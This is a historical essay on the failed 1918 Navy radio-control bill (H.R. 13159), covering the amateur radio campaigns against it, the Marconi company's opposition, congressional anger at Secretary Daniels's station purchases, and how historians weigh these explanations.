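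H.R. 13159 was a separate bill from the earlier Alexander bill and used a much more direct method, although Howeth describes the hearings of December 1918 as a revival of the earlier one. *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*, a Washington dispatch of 19 December 1918, calls it an administration bill for government ownership of all wireless stations. The 1917 bill would have made the government a favoured competitor, and its voluntary purchases covered only coastal stations. The 1918 bill was much closer to what Daniels had asked for in his letter two years earlier, but its formal title, "A bill to further regulate radio communication", did not mention government ownership.

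H.R. 13159 would have given the Secretary of the Navy control over wireless stations. Under the 1912 Act, a civilian department licensed private stations, and the government's own messages needed no licence (U.S. Congress, 1912). The Navy was a privileged user of the air, but one among many. Under the bill, a military department that ran its own stations would also have decided which others could exist.

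The bill reserved radio to the government and then listed exceptions. The list included "technical and training school stations" but not amateur stations, which amounted to a ban on them. In December a senator proposed an amendment that inserted "private or amateur" just before "technical and training school stations" and defined an amateur station, which the bill had not done.

The exception for schools would have helped very few people. Marconi Service News describes a programme of about that time in Toledo, Ohio, where the Board of Education had equipped the high schools with radio laboratories and enrolled more than 130 students. The magazine believed that Toledo was the only city in the country with a complete radio course in its schools. By comparison, thousands of amateurs had been on the air before the war.

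The Senate had its own version, the Poindexter bill. According to a modern picture caption on MDWiki, an online encyclopedia, both bills were meant to create a radio monopoly under the Navy and severely restrict private amateur activity. This is thin evidence, and the caption mentions no clause specific to the Senate bill, so it supports little more than the view that the two were companion bills.

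### The Navy's case

The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries heard witnesses on 12, 13 and 17 to 19 December 1918 (*Government Control of Radio Communication*, 1918). Daniels stated the Navy's position and described the system it had built during the war. He finished by praising the Navy's foresight in buying the Federal and Marconi stations and pleading for a law that would let it keep control. The purchases were therefore central to his case, and committee members attacked him for making them without the consent of Congress.

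The Navy's oldest argument was about interference between stations. Captain David Todd, who had used it in 1911 to argue for Navy shore stations, was now Director of Naval Communications. The argument was sound for stations that communicated with ships, which shared a few wavelengths along a crowded coast. It was weaker for the transoceanic stations, which were few and far apart, and it hardly applied to amateurs who stayed on 200 metres.

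The events of April 1917 weakened Daniels's argument about military readiness, strong as it looked after a war. The Navy had started taking over private stations the day after the declaration of war, under a law that was already five years old. Another naval witness, Captain Hooper, told the committee that the service had been "totally unprepared to handle the entire situation" and described a shortage of operators for the merchant fleet. "The amateurs saved the day", he said, and he also thanked the manufacturers and inventors, singling out Nally and the Federal company. Public ownership of the stations would not have supplied those operators. Private stations had trained many of them, and the bill would have permanently closed the ones run by amateurs.

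The danger of foreign control was the Navy's most serious argument, and it explained why officials distrusted American Marconi in particular. But the 1917 bill's limits on foreign stock and foreign officers offered a remedy that left the industry private. After the committee tabled the bill in January, naval officials other than Daniels came to accept a similar solution and supported a strong private company under American control. Daniels kept asking for a monopoly, and his July 1919 proposals covered ship-to-shore and overseas traffic.

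A student of electro-physics from Montclair, New Jersey, the only witness to support the bill on the last day of the hearings, argued that government ownership would stimulate invention and treat inventors more fairly. Kennelly had told the Department of Commerce the opposite two years earlier. There was little American experience to support either claim.

### The amendments for amateurs

Todd introduced an amendment at the hearings to deal with the amateurs. Howeth writes that it "was calculated to appease" them and largely did so, but he does not give its terms. Its tactical use is clear enough, because the Navy was fighting the companies over property and profits and had nothing to gain by also fighting thousands of hobbyists and their families.

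On 11 December, the day before the House hearings opened, the Senate ordered the printing of similar amendments that Senator Watson intended to offer to H.R. 13159. Gernsback printed them in Electrical Experimenter with his own comments, and wrote that the bill's framers had come to regret leaving amateurs out. Watson's text may be the one Todd put to the House committee, or an early version of it, but Howeth does not connect them.

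Watson's amendments defined an amateur station as one operated by a U.S. citizen "for the benefit of himself and science" and doing no genuine commercial work. The amendments would have changed the 1912 rules as follows.

| | Radio Act of 1912 | Watson's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wave | 200 metres | 225 metres |
| Shortest wave | no limit | 150 metres |
| Ordinary power limit | 1 kilowatt into the transformer | 500 watts in the antenna |
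| Reduced power limit | ½ kilowatt into the transformer | 250 watts in the antenna |
| Where the reduced limit applied | within 5 nautical miles of a naval or military station | within 150 miles of the sea, the Gulf or the Great Lakes |
| Listening | no licence | licence |

Gernsback called the wavelengths "wholly satisfactory", since they gave amateurs 25 more metres at the long end. He did not complain about the new lower limit of 150 metres, because few people then saw any use for shorter waves. He had no fundamental objection to the power limits, which were less severe than they look because the amendment measured power in the antenna, and a spark set lost much of its input before that point. The geographic limits were harsher, since a band 150 miles deep along every coast and the Great Lakes took in Boston, Hartford, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago. The government could license exceptions.

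The amendments also let the government bar anyone under fifteen from owning or using a transmitter. W. E. D. Stokes was younger than that when he went to Washington in 1910. Gernsback agreed with the age limit because he thought younger boys had caused most of the trouble and should start with a receiver.

Gernsback's strongest objection was to licences for listeners. He predicted that not one listener in a hundred would bother to apply. Thousands of jewellers set their clocks by the Navy's time signals from Arlington, and he expected many of them to switch off rather than deal with the government. He also thought the rule would do nothing to protect secrecy, because anyone who wanted to overhear a message could do so regardless of the law, important messages went in code, and the 1912 Act already punished people who disclosed what they heard. If Washington wanted a list of stations, he suggested,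 it could require shops to report who bought radio equipment, as the Navy had done during the war. This would have given the government nearly the same information without requiring anything of listeners.

Paragraph 13 worried Gernsback for another reason. It allowed the government to stop amateurs from sending during "definite periods of the night or day" and set no limit on their length. He called it a "joker", a harmless-looking clause that changes the effect of a whole bill. The Navy, he wrote, could use it to forbid sending from five in the afternoon until one in the morning, which would have left a schoolboy almost no time on the air. The Navy's peacetime ban on western amateurs in 1915 gave him some reason for suspicion. The cartoon above his article showed an amateur station of 1919 under the amended law, with a Navy Department notice on the wall forbidding the owner to operate between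 4 p.m. and 8 a.m.

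## How did the amateurs campaign against the bill?

Wireless companies led the opposition to the Navy's bill, H.R. 19350, in January 1917. By Howeth's account, every amateur association joined them except the American Radio Relay League, which under Hiram Percy Maxim "vigorously supported the measure". The League later campaigned to save amateur radio from the Navy, and in December 1918 Maxim went to Washington to speak against the Navy's next bill. Both times he wanted a law that allowed well-run amateur stations, and he left the argument over who should own commercial stations to others.

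### Why the League backed the 1917 bill

Howeth took his account from *The Wireless Age*, American Marconi's magazine. The company was fighting the bill, and the magazine backed an amateur association that competed with Maxim's, so its writers had a motive for presenting Maxim as siding with the Navy. The House committee's transcript would be better evidence, but Howeth does not cite it on this point.

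Still, what the League printed at the time fits the story. According to an editorial in the February 1917 issue of QST, written in early January, Maxim was waiting for the dates of a hearing "before the authorities in Washington". The writer understood that "the new law" might include something to control interference, and he thought matters could hardly get worse. He did not name or endorse the bill, but H.R. 19350 is the obvious candidate, since the House hearings on it opened on 11 January.

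Interference was spoiling the League's relay work. J. O. Smith, who supervised its stations in New York and Connecticut, reported in the same issue that his radio district had more than 1,000 licensed stations, most within fifty miles of the centre of New York City. Nobody there could do satisfactory long-distance work until after midnight. Arthur Hebert, who managed two of the main relay lines, complained that someone nearby had spent two weeks of evenings "sitting" on his key.

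The editorial writer blamed operators with crude transmitters, whose signals spread across wavelengths from 200 to 500 metres and drowned out everybody else. The 1912 Act already forbade such signals, but it was hard to enforce because the nearest federal inspector might be 500 miles away and never hear the offender. The magazine suggested that the government appoint the owners of the best stations as deputy inspectors. These deputies would report offenders, and the inspector would have to send them official warnings.

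Maxim's circle thought stricter regulation would affect other amateurs, not them. The ARRL later described the chief nuisances as hundreds of "little boys with spark coils", most of whom had no licence. So many spark-coil owners wrote in to defend their equipment that the March 1917 issue of QST apologised for the jokes about it, although the editors still promised to deal with the worst offenders.

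The League also depended on the goodwill of federal officials. Its relay stations could use the 425-metre wavelength only because the Commerce Department allowed it. After the Navy banned amateurs in the West, League representatives visiting Washington had raised the matter with the Commissioner of Navigation. He found that the reason for the order had passed, and the stations reopened.

Other appeals failed. The League took up the case of a Houston relay operator affected by the refusal of licences in southern Texas, and an official replied that the order came from the War Department. He wrote that he took an interest in the League's work but was "very much disappointed" in the local amateurs' behaviour. QST printed part of his letter as a warning. Its editors, who had just been to Washington, told readers that if the government had to step in, it would do so with "a very heavy hand".

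The approach of war gave Maxim another reason to be helpful. In March the League announced that it would relay coded test messages for government departments. Edgar Felix, who ran the scheme, told members that the results would determine whether the League stayed open in wartime. Since the League hoped to stay open, it had little to gain by joining the companies against the Navy, and it had no obligation to the companies. In February the editors had already wondered what the American Telephone & Telegraph Company would think if amateurs' free messages cut into its long-distance business.

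The weak point in Maxim's calculation was that the 1917 bill would have let the President close any station in peacetime, so an amateur's only real protection would have been the goodwill of whoever held office. Three months after the hearings, the government closed every amateur station in the country, including those of the League, which had tried hard to be useful.

### Bargaining for an exemption

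The next bill, the Padgett bill (H.R. 2753), was harsher. It came before the House on 9 April 1917, three days after the declaration of war, and would have handed all radio in the United States to the Navy, including amateur stations and those of other government departments. By the ARRL's account, Charles Stewart, who had spoken for amateurs at the 1912 hearing, testified against it on behalf of the Wireless Association of Pennsylvania and several other clubs. *The Wireless Age* attacked it in print. Maxim met privately with the bill's sponsors and persuaded them to exempt amateur stations if the government let them reopen. This is probably the agreement that some later accounts date to the spring of 1918.

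The Padgett bill died in committee, so the exemption never took effect. It would have had no immediate value, because every station was already shut. But winning it set the League's method for the rest of the war. Maxim had found that legislators would exempt amateurs from a bill if he asked, and that he could ask without taking a position on the Navy's dispute with the companies. The League was content with another such exemption in the summer of 1918.

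When the Navy's allies then introduced a bill with no exemption, the League objected to the omission but, by the amateurs' later account, not to Navy ownership of the commercial stations. This fits the way Maxim had treated the two earlier bills. It also fits Howeth's remark that Captain Todd's amendment, offered at the hearings, largely appeased the amateurs, since such an amendment could have satisfied only people concerned about their own stations.

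### The Little Blue Cards

Neither Continelli nor Jensen, in *Trials & Errors #80*, a column for present-day amateurs, explains how the League learned of the new bill. It would not have needed an informant, because the bill was a public document and the League had followed radio legislation closely enough to attend a hearing on it that summer.

Alerting amateurs to the bill was harder, because in late 1918 the League had neither a magazine nor any paid-up members. In earlier fights, the hobby's magazines had raised the alarm. When Congress was considering the measure that became the 1912 Act, Modern Electrics reported that "a great number" of protest letters had gone to Washington at once, even though the magazine did not think the bill would hurt amateurs.

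The League mailed all licensed amateurs small blue cards, which they came to know as the "Little Blue Cards". Jensen describes a mailing to the League's entire membership, but every membership had lapsed. Whoever addressed the cards must have worked from old membership records, the government's lists of licence holders, or both.

Many of the people on those lists were away in uniform, so the League addressed the cards to "any member of the family". Continelli writes that 80 per cent of amateurs were still overseas, which is almost certainly too high. The ARRL's estimates put at most two-thirds of amateurs in uniform, and some of them never left the United States. But even if only half were away, a card addressed to the amateur alone would have gone unanswered in half the homes it reached.

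Another advantage of writing to families was that a large share of the amateurs were under 21 and could not vote, but their fathers could. A congressman had more reason to read a letter from a voter.

According to Continelli, Maxim and the other directors paid for the cards with their own money, and the League's finances support his account. Postage on six thousand cards would have cost $60 at one cent each, the rate the League paid to mail a bulletin the following spring, and printing would have added to that. The League's treasury held $33 in February 1919, but that was after the campaign, so the League's own funds may have covered part of the cost.

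Continelli says that people who received the cards were asked to write to their congressman and urge him to defeat the bills. If so, the request went further than the League's objection, which an amendment sparing amateurs would have met. Neither Continelli nor Jensen prints the card's wording. The difference may have mattered little to recipients, such as a mother who wanted her son's station to be legal when he came home, since either outcome would have allowed that.

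Jensen quotes Clinton DeSoto, whose *Two Hundred Meters and Down* (1936) is the League's official history of the hobby, on why the campaign succeeded. DeSoto argued that amateurs lost in 1912, when thousands of them were on the air, and won in 1918, when none were, because by then they had a strong national organisation. "Strong" is a generous description, since the League had no members, magazine or money at the time. But it had a set of addresses, a few directors willing to pay for stamps, and a name that amateurs recognised from before the war, which were enough for a single mailing.

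### Maxim before the committee

The League's directors also sent Maxim to testify at the House hearings of December 1918, and several prominent clubs sent their own speakers. The printed record, *Hearings before the Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries* (1919), fills 476 pages.

Later writers mention Maxim's appearance without quoting what he said. Howeth names him in connection with the January 1917 hearings but not those of 1918. The omission may only reflect Howeth's focus on the Navy's struggle with the Marconi company, in which Maxim, who did not object to naval ownership, had no part.

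If Howeth is right about 1917, Maxim's League had supported an earlier bill to extend government power over radio before the same committee and chairman. When Maxim testified, he could therefore hardly have argued that such power was wrong in principle. He could still argue that this bill would abolish a useful hobby for no good reason, and the Navy's own witness, Hooper, supported that argument by crediting amateurs with saving the day.

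By the time Maxim spoke, the bill's supporters were already giving ground on amateurs. On 11 December, a month after the Armistice, the Senate had ordered Senator Watson's amendments printed, so a letter-writing campaign would have had very little time to prompt them. The sponsors may have heard from amateurs quickly, or they may have realized on their own that leaving out several thousand recent servicemen was a mistake.

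### Gernsback and the Prussians

Hugo Gernsback ran his own campaign, with two advantages over Maxim. His magazine, the Electrical Experimenter, was still in print, and his Radio League of America charged no dues, so nobody's membership could lapse. His June article *Amateur Radio Restored* (Gernsback, 1919) reports that the League had notified its members "last December when the freedom of the ether was threatened". He put the membership at 21,309.

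That is more than three times the number of amateurs who held licences before the war, and it should be treated with the same caution as Gernsback's other totals. People could join the list for the price of a stamp and had no reason to leave it, so by 1919 it would have included boys who had lost interest in 1916 and families that had moved. But if at least half the addresses were good, the Radio League's notices reached more homes than the blue cards did.

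Gernsback's language was much stronger than the ARRL's. He titled his January 1919 editorial "Prussianizing the American Ether". Prussia was the dominant state of the German Empire, and Americans had just spent nineteen months hearing that its militarism was the reason for the war. The February issue had a cartoon of a figure labelled "Alexander" in a caricature of a Prussian uniform. The caption at MDWiki identifies him as the Secretary of Commerce, but Joshua Alexander was still a congressman at the time.

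The comparison suited the moment, because Gernsback's readers could reason that amateurs had gone to war against Germany and had come home to find their own government planning to run radio as the Kaiser's would have. He kept to the theme in June, describing the campaign as a second war that had begun almost as soon as the Armistice was signed and was "as short as it was decisive".

The magazine probably had less effect on Congress than the notices did. The committee closed its hearings on 19 December and tabled the bill on 16 January. The January issue could have prompted letters between those dates. The February issue could have made a difference only if it went on sale well before February.

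He also inflated the number of people at risk, writing that the bill would have taken away the liberties of "over 300,000 young men". Continelli gives 5,719 as the number of licensed amateurs in 1920, the first full year after transmitting resumed, so Gernsback's total is more than fifty times as large. He may have been counting everyone who had ever listened on a home-made receiver, since Watson's amendments would have required licences for listening too. Listeners had not needed licences before, so there were no licence records to check their number against.

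Gernsback had a financial interest in defeating the bill, because a Navy monopoly without amateurs would have destroyed the market for wireless parts and for the amateur magazine he launched in July 1919, a month after claiming victory. He may still have been sincere, and his criticisms of the Watson amendments were detailed and mostly sensible. He was ready to settle for the privileges amateurs had before the war and even to accept a minimum age for transmitting, so his demands were closer to Maxim's than his headlines were.

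The two campaigns seem to have run separately. Gernsback's June article credits amateurs in general and the Radio League in particular, and does not name the ARRL. Continelli and Jensen, who tell the story from the ARRL's side, do not mention the Radio League. Relations between the leagues had been bad for some time. In April 1917 Kirwan (1917), the Radio League's chief relay organiser, attacked "a certain magazine in the East", meaning QST, in *The Washington's Birthday Relay, and the Q. R. M. League of America*. "QRM" is the operators' abbreviation for interference, and the title was apparently a joke about the ARRL's name.

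The rivals agreed that amateurs had brought some of the trouble on themselves. Gernsback admitted in June that before the war amateurs had quarrelled on the air, sworn, and annoyed government and commercial operators by hogging the wavelengths, so it was "not surprising" that the government had tried to curb them. He wanted every club to appoint expert listeners, who would warn an offender once and report him to the district's Radio Inspector the second time. The hobby magazines would print his name. QST had proposed a very similar system of volunteer deputy inspectors in February 1917.

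### The Marconi company's amateurs

Howeth names one other amateur body active in the winter of 1918–19. He writes that the Marconi company led the opposition to the bill with the help of "the National Wireless Association", which had "organized powerful support". He almost certainly means the National Amateur Wireless Association, which, according to the ARRL's history, fought the Padgett bill through *The Wireless Age*.

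American Marconi clearly backed the National Amateur Wireless Association, since it published the magazine that promoted the association and Guglielmo Marconi was the association's nominal president. Josephus Daniels endorsed the association in 1916, but three years later it was helping to defeat his bill.

The National Amateur Wireless Association's members were presumably real hobbyists, and H.R. 13159 threatened their stations as much as anyone's. But the association's sponsor had more at stake, because it still owned the big transoceanic stations. Its magazine had argued since the first drafts of the 1917 bill that government competition would stifle invention. That argument applied whether or not Congress spared amateurs, and Howeth reports that the company's side kept up its attack unchanged after Todd offered his amendment. The ARRL could have settled for an exemption, but the National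 Amateur Wireless Association could not if it followed its sponsor.

Howeth does not describe the "powerful support" or give figures for it. It might have been letters from boys, resolutions from clubs, or pressure from businessmen the company had recruited. It is therefore impossible to tell how far the association brought amateurs into the campaign and how far it lent their name to the company's own effort.

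### How many letters?

Amateurs and their families sent letters and telegrams to Washington. Continelli says there were thousands, more often from relatives than from the amateurs themselves. DeSoto, whom Jensen quotes, remembered "many a shaky plea" from mothers who had lost sons in the war and wanted Congress to preserve the hobby their sons had loved.

DeSoto's description is sentimental but believable. When QST resumed publication in June 1919, it printed a note from the mother of William Woodcock, an amateur who had died of pneumonia at the Navy's Great Lakes training station. She had written to the League's magazine to send a donation in his memory, and she might well have written to her congressman too.

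The number of letters is much less certain. The League published DeSoto's history eighteen years after the campaign, and Continelli wrote decades later still and cites no source for "thousands". Gernsback wrote only five months after the committee tabled the bill, and he had every reason to boast. He gave a figure for the young men at risk and an exact one for his league's members, but none for letters. A count from the time might appear in the committee's hearing volume or the Congressional Record, which listed petitions that members presented to the House, but even those would miss letters that never left a congressman's office.

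The size of the mailings gives a rough check on the number of letters. If the League posted about six thousand blue cards, one home in three would have had to respond to produce two thousand letters, which is a very high rate for an unsolicited card. If Gernsback's notices reached ten thousand homes, a response from one in ten would have added a thousand. A total in the low thousands is therefore possible, but it is more plausible for the campaigns combined than for the blue cards alone, which usually get the credit.

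Three thousand letters would have averaged about seven for each of the 435 members of the House. They would not have been evenly distributed, because amateurs clustered around the big cities, and J. O. Smith's district alone had held about a sixth of the country's licences. A representative from New York might have received many letters, while one from a rural district with no amateurs received none. The number sent to members of the Merchant Marine committee mattered most, since the bill would go no further unless they approved it.

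## What defeated the bill, and how much did the amateurs contribute?

H.R. 13159 never got past the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries, whose members the amateurs were trying to reach. The committee heard witnesses on five days in December 1918, put off its decision until after the Christmas recess and tabled the bill on 16 January 1919. Howeth writes that the vote was unanimous. Amateur writers have credited the amateurs' letters ever since. But the country's leading radio company and the party that had just won the elections also opposed the bill, and the Secretary of the Navy had given the committee its own grievance.

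### Daniels faces the committee

The bill became public late in November. Douglas says Joshua Alexander introduced it on the 24th, but that was a Sunday, so he probably did so a few days earlier. A Washington dispatch of 25 November, *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*, already gave the date of the first hearing. In it, naval officials argued that the country needed a practical government monopoly of radio to carry out international agreements and stop other stations from interfering with messages to the fleet. President Wilson endorsed the bill, under which the Navy would have bought the sixteen stations that American Marconi still owned.

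Daniels also made an economic argument. He claimed that before the war no private wireless company had earned an adequate return, and that in most cases the only profit had come from selling stock. He blamed interference and concluded that radio could be profitable only as a complete monopoly. This argument supported having a single operator, but not necessarily the Navy, as Daniels eventually conceded. In his last annual report, for fiscal year 1920, he wrote that the government should either control radio exclusively or make it a private monopoly.

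When Daniels testified on 12 December, he met what Douglas calls "an atmosphere of antagonism" because of the stations he had already bought. In May 1918 the Navy had acquired the Federal Telegraph Company, for which American Marconi had offered $1.6 million, and in November it had paid $1.4 million for American Marconi's low-power stations on ship and shore. Congress had voted no money for either purchase, so Daniels had used general naval funds. George Edmonds of Pennsylvania told him that after the committee "refused to bring out a bill" for buying wireless apparatus, "you utilized the government's money to purchase this wireless apparatus", and accused him of forcing a radio monopoly on the government. William Greene of Massachusetts joined the attack.

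Edmonds may have been simplifying. The committee had not finished with the earlier bill when the United States broke with Germany in February 1917, and Howeth mentions no refusal. In Douglas's account, the committee declined to report a purchase bill that year because the Navy already controlled the stations, but that control began only in April. Either way, Daniels had asked Congress for money to buy private stations, failed to get it and then found it elsewhere. Because the Constitution leaves spending to Congress, a member could object to that without having any opinion about radio.

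American Marconi's president and general manager testified on 17 December. On the 19th, the last day of the hearings, private companies, equipment manufacturers and the Radio Club of America all spoke against the bill. The committee then broke for Christmas.

### Anger at the purchases

Members kept attacking Daniels after they had disposed of his bill. Frederick Rowe of New York, who sat on the committee, wanted the House to have the Attorney General force the Navy to sell the Federal and Marconi properties back to their owners. Two weeks after the vote, James Mann of Illinois told the House that Daniels had broken the law and "ought to be impeached". A week later Congress amended the naval appropriations bill to bar Daniels from using any of the money to acquire radio systems. The amendment's sponsor said the purchases had "brought down a storm upon the department".

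Amateurs had no part in this quarrel, and the congressmen were not simply repeating the companies' complaints. The Marconi Company (1919) told employees in its January staff magazine that it no longer needed the small coast stations it had sold, so Rowe was proposing to return property that the company had been content to give up.

Anger over the purchases is the best-supported explanation for the bill's failure. Named congressmen raised the purchases on the first day of the hearings and were still pursuing the matter three weeks after the vote. The anger does not explain everything, because Congress could have punished Daniels and still passed his bill. The appropriations amendment did punish him, and it left open who should run radio in future. But the purchases had damaged the committee's trust in Daniels just when he was asking it for more power.

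### The election

Edmonds, Greene, Rowe and Mann were all Republicans, so it is hard to tell how much of their anger was partisan. The Republicans had won both houses of Congress in November 1918, and Daniels was a prominent member of a Democratic administration. Douglas argues that Republicans were eager to exploit public frustration with wartime controls after muting their opposition for two years. Howeth writes that with the Republicans in control, government ownership was close to a utopian idea.

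The Republicans, however, did not take control of Congress until 4 March 1919, after the committee had voted. The committee that tabled the bill still had a Democratic chairman, Alexander, who had introduced the bill himself. If the vote was unanimous, as Howeth says, Alexander either voted to shelve his own bill or did not vote. The committee's Democrats also abandoned a measure that their President had endorsed.

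The election probably influenced the committee's Democrats because little time remained before Republicans took control of Congress. The old Congress would end forty-seven days after the committee's vote. In that time the bill would have had to pass the House and then the Senate, in competition with the appropriations bills and the business of ending the war. Any bill unfinished on 4 March would lapse, and the Republicans would decide what replaced it. Wilson, who might have pressed his party, had sailed for the Paris peace conference in early December. A Democrat on the committee could see that he would be voting for an unpopular bill with almost no chance of becoming law, and that the next chairman would be a Republican. That chairman was Greene, who had attacked Daniels at the first hearing.

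This explanation does not depend on letters from anyone, but it leaves the Democrats' votes the hardest to explain. Republican hostility accounts for the Republican votes, but the Democrats could have been responding to the calendar, resentment over the purchases, their mail or all of these. The histories by Howeth and Douglas do not show which.

### Railways and telephones

The government had been running the railways since December 1917 and the telegraphs and telephones since the summer of 1918. Douglas thinks this experience defeated Daniels, because Congress and the public were judging government control in general while he kept citing the Navy's good record with radio.

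Government control of other industries had a poor record. Many people had supported public ownership of the telephones because they expected lower rates, but long-distance rates rose by 20 per cent, and new subscribers had to pay a connection charge that local commissions had refused the Bell companies for years. The Bell system still lost more than $13 million under government control, of which the Treasury repaid $9 million. William McAdoo, the director-general of the railways, had paid for large wage increases with large rate increases.

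Some of this evidence comes too late to explain a vote in January 1919. Nobody could have known the full telephone deficit until the government returned the system that summer. The sharpest press comments Douglas quotes also date from that summer, when Daniels was trying again with a new proposal. By then readers had seen six more months of federal management, and the *New York Times* warned against the government's "bungling and paralyzing hand upon private business".

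Opinion was also less united in January than Douglas implies. The Congressional Record (1919) for the week before the committee's vote lists a petition from a lodge of boilermakers and shipbuilders in Grafton, West Virginia, for the government to keep operating the railways, and a resolution from the commercial travellers of Portland, Maine, for their return to private owners under government regulation. Railway workers had gained from federal control, while travelling salesmen had paid for it. McAdoo had asked Congress in December to keep the railways for five more years.

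Few people outside the trade had any such stake in wireless. Most Americans had never sent a wireless message, and Douglas found that the magazines ignored the bill when Alexander brought it back in 1918. Weariness with wartime control therefore probably made congressmen more suspicious of government control in general but prompted few complaints to them about radio. People who did write to Washington about the bill most likely had a station, a relative with a station, or money in the business.

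### The companies' case

American Marconi had the most money at stake. John Griggs, its president, and Edward Nally, its general manager, told the committee that the company was "unalterably opposed" to the bill. They released profit figures for 1914 to 1917 to answer Daniels's claim that private wireless was unprofitable. They also pleaded for the company's 23,000 stockholders, who had received only two dividends in sixteen years and would now lose their investment "when success was in sight". That dividend record weakened their first argument, since it was close to what Daniels had been saying. Their better argument was that investors had borne the losses while the technology was immature, and the government now proposed to buy the business just as it was becoming profitable.

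Griggs and Nally also charged that the Navy would permanently censor commercial and newspaper messages. Their company had experienced Navy censorship before. In September 1914, when the United States was neutral, Daniels closed its station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, for forwarding a British cruiser's order for provisions and newspapers. The company was already suing over the Navy's censors, but the judge ruled that his court had no jurisdiction, and the station stayed shut until January 1915. During the war, Postmaster General Albert Burleson had made censorship widely resented. The charge gave people who owned no radio shares a reason to dislike the bill, and it would have interested newspapers, which sent and received news by wireless.

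Manufacturers had a different reason to worry. Under the bill, a single buyer would have dominated the American market for commercial radio equipment, and some firms knew how the Navy could treat a supplier. During the war, orders swamped Crocker-Wheeler, which made nearly all the motor-generators used in radio sets. Stanford Hooper, the naval officer who managed radio supply, threatened a government takeover unless the firm gave its blueprints to General Electric. Crocker-Wheeler avoided the demand by proposing Triumph Electric as the second source instead. But manufacturers also had something to lose from a break with the Navy, which had bought heavily from them and protected them from patent suits.

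Hooper then helped the bill's opponents at the hearings. He told the committee that the manufacturers had borrowed money and worked overtime to meet the Navy's needs, and that the country had a duty to see them properly rewarded. He also said that American Marconi, whose remaining stations the bill would have taken over, had suffered more than anyone from the war. The Marconi Company printed his remarks in its staff magazine under the heading "Navy Thanks Marconi".

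Radio engineers' opposition to the later bill is harder to document than their opposition to the earlier one, which the president of their Institute criticised in 1916. The engineer who opposed the later bill most clearly in December 1918, Paul Godley of Montclair, New Jersey, spoke for amateurs.

All this made the company a formidable opponent, and Griggs told the press he doubted the bill would get out of committee. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was a former Attorney General who had lobbied Congress on radio for years, and he was right. American Marconi's influence was limited, though, because many officials regarded it as a British company. After the bill failed, naval officers arranged for an American corporation to buy it out. Congress had little reason to favor American Marconi, so the company must have influenced it more through its arguments than through its popularity.

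### What the letters could have done

Douglas, who does not write from the League's side, confirms that amateur representatives, including Hiram Percy Maxim, "deluged congressmen with letters of opposition" and lobbied hard. She describes them as joining the Marconi executives, which gives them a secondary role. Continelli's popular amateur account credits them with much more, saying that grassroots opposition "overwhelmed" Congress, which killed the bills as a result.

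The letters could have influenced the vote, but they came too late to affect the committee's initial mood. Fifty-two days passed between the dispatch that announced the hearings and the decision to table the bill. In that time the League had to print and address its cards, the Post Office had to deliver them, and families had to write their letters. Some letters may have arrived before Edmonds rebuked Daniels on 12 December, but most probably came later, and the Christmas recess gave the campaign four extra weeks. The printed hearings of the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries end on 19 December, so they do not record how members reacted to mail that arrived over the holiday.

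None of the congressmen's remarks that Howeth and Douglas record mention amateurs or their letters. In *Amateur Radio Battles Through Difficulties*, Jensen credits the mothers' pleas "in combination with a few congressmen who stood behind the amateurs" but does not name the congressmen.

A greater difficulty for the amateur account is that the committee could easily have satisfied the amateurs without giving up the bill. Captain David Todd had offered an amendment for them, and Howeth thinks it largely worked. Some amateurs wanted better terms. Godley, appearing for the Radio Club of America, opposed the bill but told the committee that if it passed, his club would accept it if amateurs could get licences for both sending and receiving and operate anywhere except within five miles of a naval station. The Senate amendments would have required reduced power within 150 miles of the coast, an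 area that included Godley's own town. His five-mile limit was almost the same as the five nautical miles in the 1912 Act, and he accepted the licences for listeners that Hugo Gernsback hated.

By 19 December the committee knew roughly what concession would quiet the amateurs, and it was a small one. It could have reported the bill with Todd's amendment or with Godley's more generous version. Instead it set the whole bill aside, which suggests that its main objections were to government ownership and to Daniels, neither of which an amendment for amateurs could address.

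The letters may still have had a small effect. A Democrat on the committee had to justify dropping the administration's bill to himself, and perhaps to the White House. Letters from families whose sons had served as radio operators gave him a respectable reason unrelated to party or the quarrel over money. This is plausible, but nobody has found a statement from a congressman confirming it.

### How historians divide the credit

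Writers who disagree about the bill wrote from different positions. Clinton DeSoto wrote the League's own history and drew the lesson that amateurs needed a national organisation. He based this on the contrast between the defeat of 1912 and the victory of 1918. In 1936, the year DeSoto's book came out, Maxim died, and the ARRL then published a tribute crediting Maxim with directing "an awful battle with the Navy" and writing the blue card himself. The book and the tribute came from the same organisation at about the same time, so they cannot confirm each other. Continelli and Jensen later retold the story for new generations of amateurs.

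The two measures DeSoto contrasts differed in too many ways to show how much the amateurs mattered. The 1912 Act was a licensing law that left the companies in business, and Congress passed it a few months after the *Titanic* sank, with an international treaty to honour. Under the 1918 bill, the government would have bought out an industry just after a war. The intervening bills also weaken his case. The 1917 bill, which gave the government much less, failed to leave committee even though the League supported it. The Padgett bill, which would have given the Navy everything, failed that spring after Maxim had obtained an exemption and stopped opposing it. Congress also ignored Daniels's July 1919 request for a naval monopoly. It refused to put radio under the Navy whether the League supported the bill, opposed it or was satisfied by an exemption.

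Howeth, a retired naval captain, attributes the Navy's failure to get its monopoly mostly to American Marconi and partly to the election. He took his account of the 1917 fight from the company's magazine, which may have influenced his view of its leading role. His opinion that Todd's amendment satisfied most amateurs also suited the Navy, because it implied that the Navy had never been their enemy. Godley's testimony shows that Howeth made the amateurs sound more content than they were, since a leading club asked for better terms and still opposed the bill.

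Douglas was writing a history of how control of radio passed from individual inventors and amateurs to corporations and the military, so she had every reason to notice the amateurs. Yet she explains the defeat mainly by public hostility to government ownership, the election and Daniels's misjudgement of Congress, which makes her account the most useful check on DeSoto's. Her evidence is weakest on the public mood, which she documents largely from newspapers, some of them published after the vote. She and Howeth both treat the defeat as a prelude to the founding of the Radio Corporation of America, a subject on which Douglas refers readers to the economic historian Hugh Aitken. An account focused on the outcome for companies can easily overlook the amateurs.

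### The British comparison

The British state kept control of wireless after the war, but it had gained that control long before. The Post Office had run the inland telegraphs since 1870. From 1904 anyone sending or receiving by wireless needed a licence from the Postmaster General, and in 1909 the Post Office bought the Marconi company's coast stations. The government silenced British amateurs in 1914, as Wilson did American ones in 1917. When the war ended, Parliament had no major takeover of wireless to debate, because the Post Office already held much of the authority that Daniels was asking Congress to give him.

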